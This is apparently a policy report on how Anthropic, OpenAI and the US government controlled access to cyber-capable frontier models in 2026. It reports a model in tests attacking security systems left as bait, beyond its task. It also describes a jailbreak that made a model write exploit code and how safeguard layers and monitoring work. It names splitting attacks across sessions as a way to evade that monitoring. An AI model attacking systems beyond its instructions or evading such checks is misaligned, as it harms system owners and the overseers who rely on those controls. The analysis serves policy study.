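VulnCheck's point about quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a tool that countless programs use to transfer data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out without such a review, which left the maintainers who received them to do the checking.

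In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) had already complained about the lack of detail, found something "fishy" in the data, and objected to being asked to take the company's word for it. Anthropic does have a reason for secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw would reveal it to attackers. The industry convention is to wait 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Anyone can use it later to confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered the finding, but it can't be used to judge the finding's quality.

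### Why patching limits the value of a head start

A flaw that a defender has found but not fixed is as useful to an attacker as one that nobody has found. After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it, write a patch that doesn't break the program, and release the patch, and then every user has to install it. Finding flaws is no longer the slowest step, so how much safer the software gets now depends on the slowest of these later steps.

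Between 22 May and 2 November, open-source maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open, even if Anthropic sent no more. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Both estimates are crude. Some of the open reports are mistaken or describe flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, and some patches have gone uncounted. But maintainers could clear the backlog in a year only if it were several times smaller than it looks.

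Finding more flaws would therefore have added little to this part of the head start. It may even have done some harm, because maintainers have to read each report to learn whether it matters, and time spent on false alarms delays patches. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. A store of confirmed, unpatched flaws would also be valuable to anyone who stole it.

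Companies can patch their own code much faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, customers of a product built on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, patched over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the firms fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. A head start helps Microsoft or Mozilla, which have paid engineers and automatic updates, much more than it helps a project that two people maintain in their spare time.

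In June, Anthropic said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards reporting them, fixing them and getting patches installed. By then, many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches. This should make patches easier to write, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust a patch that a model wrote.

### The April dispute over adding 70 users

At the end of April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's proposal to give about 70 more organisations access, which would have brought the total from about 50 to about 120. According to the article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, officials told the company that they were worried about security. One unnamed source added that some officials doubted Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many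 users without hampering the government's own use.

These two reasons have different support. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reported that an administration official confirmed the objection to Bloomberg on the night of 29 April, but it cited only the Journal for the worry about compute. Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg that night, then told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was talking with the government about bringing in more parties (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*).

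Suppose Anthropic divides a fixed amount of compute for Mythos Preview equally among its users. If the number of users grows from 50 to 120, each user's share falls from 2% to about 0.83%, or about 42% of what it was. Anthropic would need 2.4 times as much compute to give each user the same amount as before.

This example assumes that the supply cannot grow, that existing users already take up all of it, that newcomers want as much as everyone else, and that the government has no priority. Changing any of these assumptions can change the result. If the first 50 users had been using only 40% of the supply, 70 more with the same needs would have brought the total to 96%, leaving enough for everyone. If Anthropic had reserved capacity for government agencies, the companies would have borne the whole cut. The Journal noted that AI companies can give some users priority in this way. It also reported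 recent deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more computing power, although that capacity would take time to arrive.

Outsiders can't tell who was right without figures for the supply and use of compute. Each side also had a motive for its claim. A company that admits to a compute shortage worries its customers, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, had already speculated that a shortage was one reason for the small list. The administration was in litigation with Anthropic over the military's use of its models, while several agencies were eager to use Mythos Preview.

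Whatever the obstacle was, it did not last long. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations, more than twice as many as the company had proposed in April, and said the company had worked with the US government beforehand. If the supply of computing power were fixed, each of the roughly 200 users would get a quarter of the original share. Either the supply had grown, it had not been the limit, or users were getting by with less.

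The government's influence is the more lasting part of this episode. The press reports mention no law or order that let the White House veto a customer. Officials objected privately to a company that wanted better relations with them, and the public learned of the objection from unnamed sources. Later in June, the government intervened more formally in the release of new models.

### The users who were not on the list

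Recent events supported the security objection. Lowenkron and Anderson, citing a person familiar with the matter and documents that Bloomberg had seen, report that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic said later in April that it was investigating possible unauthorised access.

A developer can choose which organisations to give access to a model, but it has less control over who uses the model through them. It depends on each organisation's employees and suppliers to be careful, including with login details. The restriction on Claude Mythos Preview failed within hours, even though Anthropic had chosen some of the most security-conscious companies in the world.

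Each additional member gives outsiders another possible route to the model. If, for illustration, each organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider reach the model, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39% with 50 members, 70% with 120 and 87% with 200. On these assumptions, the White House's concern about expansion was reasonable, but even the original list would have been unlikely to keep the model contained for several years.

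Unauthorized access to a model is less serious than a leak of its weights, because the developer can cut off an intruder's access. The list could therefore keep most attackers from using Claude Mythos Preview for some months, even if a few people got around it, provided Anthropic monitored how members used the model.

### For and against a small list

The main argument for a small list is that a few dozen organisations can improve security for billions of people, because a fix to Windows or to the core of Linux protects everyone who installs the update. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it chose the June group. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. A short list is also easier to vet, and each member can get closer attention.

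But large software products contain many small ones, such as code libraries that a handful of volunteers maintain, and a flaw there can be as damaging as one in the large company's own code. Power, water and healthcare were also poorly represented until June. Anthropic itself doesn't think a short list can be enough for long, and wrote in its June announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

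The list also gave an advantage to firms that were already powerful. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco sell security products, and smaller competitors without Mythos Preview had to do the same work with weaker tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. By then, OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organisations for access to its own models.

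A fair answer to this objection is that excluding the large security firms for the sake of competition would have left their many customers less safe. Anthropic also suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from industry and government, might eventually be the right one to run such work. That would answer the objection better than a longer list does, because a private company would no longer be choosing which of its customers' competitors get access. Six months later, Anthropic was still choosing, and the US government shared in the decision for the most sensitive cases.

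Small maintainers have the strongest complaint. In April, most of them received the model's reports but had no access to the model, so they got extra work without the tool that might have helped with it. Anthropic could point out that the Linux Foundation was a partner, that it had donated $4 million itself, and that maintainers could apply for access through a scheme. In August it added a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists patching flaws in widely used projects as the first of the fund's three purposes, and that is where the need is greatest. But the credits pay for using a model, not for maintainers' time, which many of them lack.

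### From a list to an application

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had reduced the safeguards on weaker models for vetted security teams. Anyone who meets the conditions can now apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models, including the successors to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), describes the levels.

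- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming reported flaws. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers and open-source maintainers. They prove their identity with an official document, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised break-in tests. Only organisations can apply, with evidence such as testers' professional certificates, and each may approve up to 75 people.
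- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government, and the limit is 25 people. Existing Glasswing members move to this level.

The conditions address some weaknesses of a list of organisations. At the two upper levels, an organisation must confirm that it runs background checks, uses logins that resist phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords) and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic keeps records of what most members do with the models to look for misuse. A security firm needs separate approval before it uses the models for clients, and it can't yet sell a product that lets clients send their own requests.

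The change gives small maintainers some access, but less than the first partners had. Someone working alone can get help confirming that a flaw is real, but help developing an exploit to show how serious it is is still limited to organisations.

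## OpenAI's verification of cyber defenders

A week after Anthropic announced its chosen list, OpenAI invited defenders to apply. It planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams fuller access to its models' security capabilities once they had verified their identities. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, and hoped to automate them over time.

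OpenAI started this programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot in February 2026. It later became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider collection of security models, tools and partnerships. OpenAI now also calls the programme "Daybreak access".

### How a defender gets in

Individuals apply on a web page. They upload a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processes, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes. Businesses ask their OpenAI representative to approve a whole team, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026).

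Approval at this first level makes the filters on existing models less likely to block security work, but it doesn't give access to a new model. In February, for example, OpenAI's classifiers moved suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to an older model with weaker cyber skills, according to the company's *Cyber Safety*.

Defenders who want more have to apply again and show that they do security work. OpenAI added these levels during 2026:

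| Start | Access | Who could get it | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals with verified identity, approved teams | Fewer blocked requests on existing models |
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | Fewer refusals, analysis of compiled programs without their source code |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised break-in tests, controlled proof that an exploit works |
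| August | Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work |
| August | Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations with advanced needs | GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for exploit development and vulnerability research |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of how responses differ between access levels. One request was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The next request was to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 refused even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack, tried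 it on a test server and reported details of the machine it had broken into.

An identity check shows who an applicant is, but not whether the owner of a web address has agreed to have it tested. For that, OpenAI relies on users' legal declarations, limits on approved uses, and monitoring. To guard against stolen passwords, it also began requiring stronger login protection from 1 June for individuals using the most permissive models, and a hardware security key (a physical device used to log in) from 1 September for every individual in Daybreak.

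### The principle and the upper levels

OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to people who protect critical infrastructure three weeks after declaring that nobody should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves. The company reasonably defended the limit by saying the model was meant to be more willing than GPT-5.5 to do risky security work, but not much more capable. People left out could still use GPT-5.5 with trusted access, which could already handle most legitimate tasks.

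But the tasks it would not handle included authorised penetration tests, which are part of many defenders' jobs. Access also required more than proof of identity. A skilled researcher with no connection to a power company or a hospital could prove their identity and still not qualify, because OpenAI had decided centrally whose defence work came first.

The conflict was there from the start, because OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to a small group of vetted users in the same April announcement that set out the principle. Willison noticed that users had to fill out an extra form to apply for the best tools, and doubted that this differed much from Anthropic's approach.

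OpenAI's principle describes the lowest level of access fairly well. At higher levels, the company has tended to start with a small group it selects and widen access as it gains experience. By August, approved individuals could apply for Daybreak Red. This is more open than Anthropic's Red Team Access, which only organisations can join.

### What the Daybreak levels change

Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red relax different safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the external filters that screen security requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's own refusal training in place. Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

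OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. OpenAI reported these figures itself, and TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* could not verify them. They suggest that nearly all the blocking of the riskiest requests comes from refusal training, so OpenAI needed a differently trained model to serve the people who do this work.

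Red access doesn't always bring better results. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits in one test and at finding serious unknown flaws in another. It did worse in a third test, on finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter reports. Sol also did better on a harder exploit test under the standard step limit.

Some organisations benefit from the models without using them. Sixteen companies, including IBM, KPMG, Cisco and CrowdStrike, can use Daybreak models on their clients' systems. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) explains that the clients receive the findings but never the model. This helps companies with no staff to run such a tool, but safeguards such as logging and human review vary from one job to the next, so clients depend on their contracts for protection.

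### One Astra, several sets of permissions

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

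In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware set by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. The Critical rating therefore rests largely on OpenAI's own tests. Outsiders can't repeat those tests yet because OpenAI has withheld the names of the affected products, some of which may still be unpatched.

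OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The general version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code but refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced work and planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue.

Several layers of safeguards separate the general version from the more permissive one:

1. OpenAI trained the model to refuse forbidden requests. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test left out the other layers.
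2. In higher-risk uses, classifiers watch the activity inside the model while it writes. If the pattern suggests a harmful answer, the system pauses the output until a separate check has judged the text.
3. A fast classifier looks for messages about cybersecurity or biology and sends them to a second model. That model compares the answer with a list of harms and blocks it if the risk is too high. For users outside trusted access, it also restricts large-scale searches for flaws and the chaining of exploits.
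4. OpenAI reviews accounts that show a worrying pattern, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. It can tighten their restrictions, suspend them or ban them.

Trusted access loosens some of these restrictions for a particular account, mainly in the third layer, but monitoring continues and the most dangerous kinds of help stay blocked. OpenAI can also make Astra stricter for accounts it considers risky, so that it refuses most dual-use requests.

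When asked to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For mock attacks, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests, most of which GPT-5.6-Cyber had carried out.

Much therefore depends on an account setting. Anyone who takes over a Blue account gets a model that usually writes the exploit. An honest programmer without one gets less help than before, because GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of the same exploit tasks with standard safeguards. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would also interrupt some legitimate work unrelated to security, especially long tasks. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the problem and continue, but a task sent through the programming interface stops.

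### What European defenders have done with access

The fullest test of access in Europe comes from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions. They used frontier models to review 27 software projects and published a joint report in November. OpenAI writes that the projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible issues and confirmed 95% of them. That is about 84 issues, or three per project.

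This is a good result, and more convincing than a contractor's confirmation rate because the people responsible for the code judged the issues. But the 88 issues are only those that maintainers assessed. OpenAI's summary omits how many issues the models first raised and how many the agencies discarded before contacting anyone. The 95% also covers all the models in the review, including other companies' models, so it can't be credited to Daybreak alone.

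ENISA separately used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software used by EU institutions, and developers have fixed all four. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* describes the most serious one, in a program for tracking vulnerabilities. The program did not check whether somebody had already used an account recovery link, so an attacker might have been able to reuse it to reset the password and take over the account.

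CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. Its researchers directed the work and tested each finding on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed. This is better evidence of a benefit than a long list of possible flaws would be, though six is a small number. Since people and models worked together, it is hard to say how much the models added.

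OpenAI says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month to help protect its networks. That would be enough for 3,000 attempts at the simulated company network described earlier, at the 100 million tokens AISI allowed for each. The total includes the text fed into the models, which can grow quickly when a model rereads the same code. It measures only use, and OpenAI doesn't say how many flaws NATO found or fixed.

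Slow patching limits these gains, as it did with Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that 45% of the IT service management providers surveyed for ENISA's 2026 assessment took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

### Who is left out and what the checks cost

Verification excludes some honest defenders. People without a suitable identity document can't use the simple route, and researchers who work under a pseudonym may not want to. OpenAI is also restricting access from countries and organisations it considers high-risk, which could shut out defenders there along with attackers. OpenAI may withhold its most permissive models from customers whose contracts prevent it from keeping their data, or who reach the models through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they do. Some of these customers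 want privacy because their work is sensitive.

Even ENISA, a well-known public agency, needed months of discussions with OpenAI before it got access in July, according to Clubic. National agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access, but their access depends on decisions by an American company.

A small hospital or water company may pass every check and still be unable to pay for the model or for someone to run it. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits in February. In September, it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

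OpenAI's announcements don't include a cost per applicant. The identity check for individuals is probably cheap because it is automated. Checking an organisation's work, setting limits for its use and watching its accounts all take staff time and must continue after approval. Users also need security keys, have to complete paperwork and give up some privacy.

### What an approved user could still do

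OpenAI forbids users approved for trusted access from stealing data, deploying malicious software or testing systems without authorisation. In May, it said its safeguards would continue to block credential theft and the exploitation of other people's systems.

The rules can be hard to enforce. In one of OpenAI's examples from August, a user asks for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with Blue access. A team staging a mock attack might need such a tool, but a thief could use it to enter somebody's accounts, because cookies often keep people logged in.

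A dishonest user could also divide an attack into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI lists this among the threats it plans for, along with stolen accounts and approved users who go beyond their agreed work. Its announcements of the programme don't include how many approved accounts it has investigated or suspended. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, since misuse might be rare or might go unnoticed. It would help a good deal if OpenAI published how many accounts it has approved, how many it has suspended and why.

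Verifying users also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. An honest Daybreak customer could therefore cause harm by accident. OpenAI urges customers to run the models in isolated environments and to use a setting that reviews risky actions before they happen.

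### Verification or a chosen list

The main argument for verification is that it reaches far more people than a carefully chosen list. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are attackers. If the check catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants, it admits 9,405 defenders and 10 attackers, and turns away 495 defenders. A list of 50 carefully chosen organisations might admit no attackers, but it would leave thousands of defenders with weaker tools.

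These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the choice depends on what the access adds to attackers' abilities. Ten attackers matter little if they get roughly what another company's model would give them, but a great deal if they become able to break into well-protected systems. That is a good argument for using identity checks for modest abilities and limiting the strongest ones to a short list of users. Unlike open access, verification also ties each account to a name, which makes misuse easier to trace. This should deter amateurs more than government hackers or criminal groups with stolen documents.

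By October, the two companies' systems had become much more alike. Anthropic had replaced its list with applications and levels, and OpenAI was giving Astra's strongest abilities to a small group first. OpenAI had begun admitting individuals earlier than Anthropic, which helped independent researchers and small maintainers.

In both systems, the company that sells the model sets the conditions for access, but the European Commission wants a say. The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports that the Commission will work with ENISA on a "European blueprint" of conditions under which public and private organisations could get advanced AI for cybersecurity. Public criteria would be closer to OpenAI's stated principle than OpenAI's own selection of early users is, provided the companies accepted the criteria and applicants could challenge a refusal.

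## The US government's limits on who could use new models in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government began deciding which customers could use new American AI models. A Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. In April, the White House had objected to a longer list of Mythos users, but privately and without a published order.

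### The voluntary order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. He had postponed a ceremony for a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for vetting new models. They would develop a classified test of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the first outside users.

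In the order, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports usually describe them as the 30 days before public release. A developer that gives partners a month with a model before selling it could therefore show it to the government two months before the public gets it.

The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licences for new models. It also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse would coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute patches.

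### From launch to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States,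 including its own foreign employees.

The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). By midnight, it had switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
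| 26 June | No customers | US organisations on a government-approved list |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | The approved organisations, with Anthropic seeking to add others |

Lutnick allowed the partial return on 26 June in a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. He reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

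In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing them and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

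### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which control the goods, software and "technology" that American companies may send abroad. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Companies normally check a published list to see whether they need a licence. The Biden administration added model weights to the list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule.

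Lutnick instead sent an "is informed" letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control office, can use such a letter to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

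The regulations can also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats the release as an export, called a deemed export, to that person's home country.

The letter cited the power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the power to require licences when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these powers to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

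It is also doubtful whether Anthropic exported anything. Customers send requests and get answers, but never receive the model's weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

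Distillation lets a foreign laboratory copy some of a model's abilities, so the government could argue that giving access to a model amounts to transferring it. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the same regulations let companies give foreign nationals in the United States a program's machine-readable code, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted whole models and did not mention particular answers.

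Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

### Why a rule on nationality stopped service to everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. An IP address gives a rough location and a payment card gives a billing address, but neither shows citizenship. Even a foreign passport would not have shown whether the rule applied to a user, because foreign citizens with permanent residence in the United States were exempt.

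Business customers were even harder to screen by nationality, because a company's account can carry requests from hundreds of employees and from programs that call the model automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the rule could apply when a foreign employee uses the model indirectly through a company's internal tools. Anthropic would have needed every business customer to sort its staff by nationality that same evening.

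Any check would also have had to be nearly perfect. If Fable 5 had, say, 100 million foreign users and Anthropic identified 99% of them, a million would still have had access. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Shutting off all access was therefore the safest course for the company. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It cut off American customers, although the order was aimed at foreigners. The ban on foreign employees might also have made the models less safe, because Anthropic could have needed some of them to fix the jailbreak.

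Lutnick's second letter avoided these problems by naming organisations and exempting their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic could follow that rule because it knows which organisations it serves.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's second letter. At the administration's request, OpenAI opened the model only to a small group of partners. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports roughly 20 customers, none of which OpenAI named. Project Glasswing had about ten times as many organisations in June. Officials approved each customer individually, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web (2026).

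The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluated the model. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Lutnick two days before launch. According to Quartz (2026), the resulting list went beyond the voluntary review in the June order. The agencies had not finished designing that review.

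Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a "short-term step" and the best path to a wider release within weeks. But OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, developers and businesses. OpenAI wanted the government to agree to a "repeatable process" for later models.

OpenAI had itself limited its strongest cyber models to small groups, but those were specialised versions for security work. Sol was a general model, so the government's limit also affected people who wanted it for ordinary programming or research. OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's risk threshold. But it acknowledged that combining Sol with other tools might create unforeseen risks, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

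This time, OpenAI agreed without a formal order from the government. It had just seen a competitor lose two models in an evening, so it is hard to know how freely it agreed. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the voluntary route. Spencer Fane calls the framework coercive in practice.

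### The case for intervening, and the evidence

The government argued that a company should not be the only judge of whether its product endangers national security. A company loses money whenever it holds a model back, and it can't see the intelligence that officials see. It was reasonable to worry about Fable 5, because only its safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5.

According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler defended the directive by testifying that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and had acted on its evaluation of the risks of spreading this one. White House adviser David Sacks gave a further reason, saying that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that the company had refused.

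Anthropic agreed with part of this, saying in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about the facts and the procedure.

The government offered little public evidence. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Kessler said that no other department had reviewed the directive, because "is informed" letters do not require such a review. Kessler also said that assessing models was CAISI's job. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, their finding weakens the government's case, though strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

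Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that the Amazon report said Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique might have achieved against harder targets. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the company was again judging its own product.

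Anthropic later proposed four criteria for scoring a jailbreak: how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. If the comparison is right, the Amazon technique scores low on the first. But Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, so it might score high for being easy to use and easy to find.

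Independent experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, said that almost nobody in the industry believed the action had "any factual basis". He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found that any risk was also present in other public models, including Chinese ones. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The letter carries less weight than Stamos's review because it is unclear how many signatories had seen the evidence.

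Matthew Ferren's Council on Foreign Relations article, *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, argues that reactive restrictions waste the time defenders have before China acquires similar models and damage allies' trust in the United States. The article cites estimates that leading Chinese models are three to eight months behind American ones. The 18 days of controls would use up about a fifth of a three-month lead, or 7% of an eight-month one.

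The actual loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and defenders already knew of more flaws than they could patch. The damage to trust is harder to measure, and Ferren's evidence for it is mainly one allied leader's reported warning.

Members of Congress from both parties objected to the procedure. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

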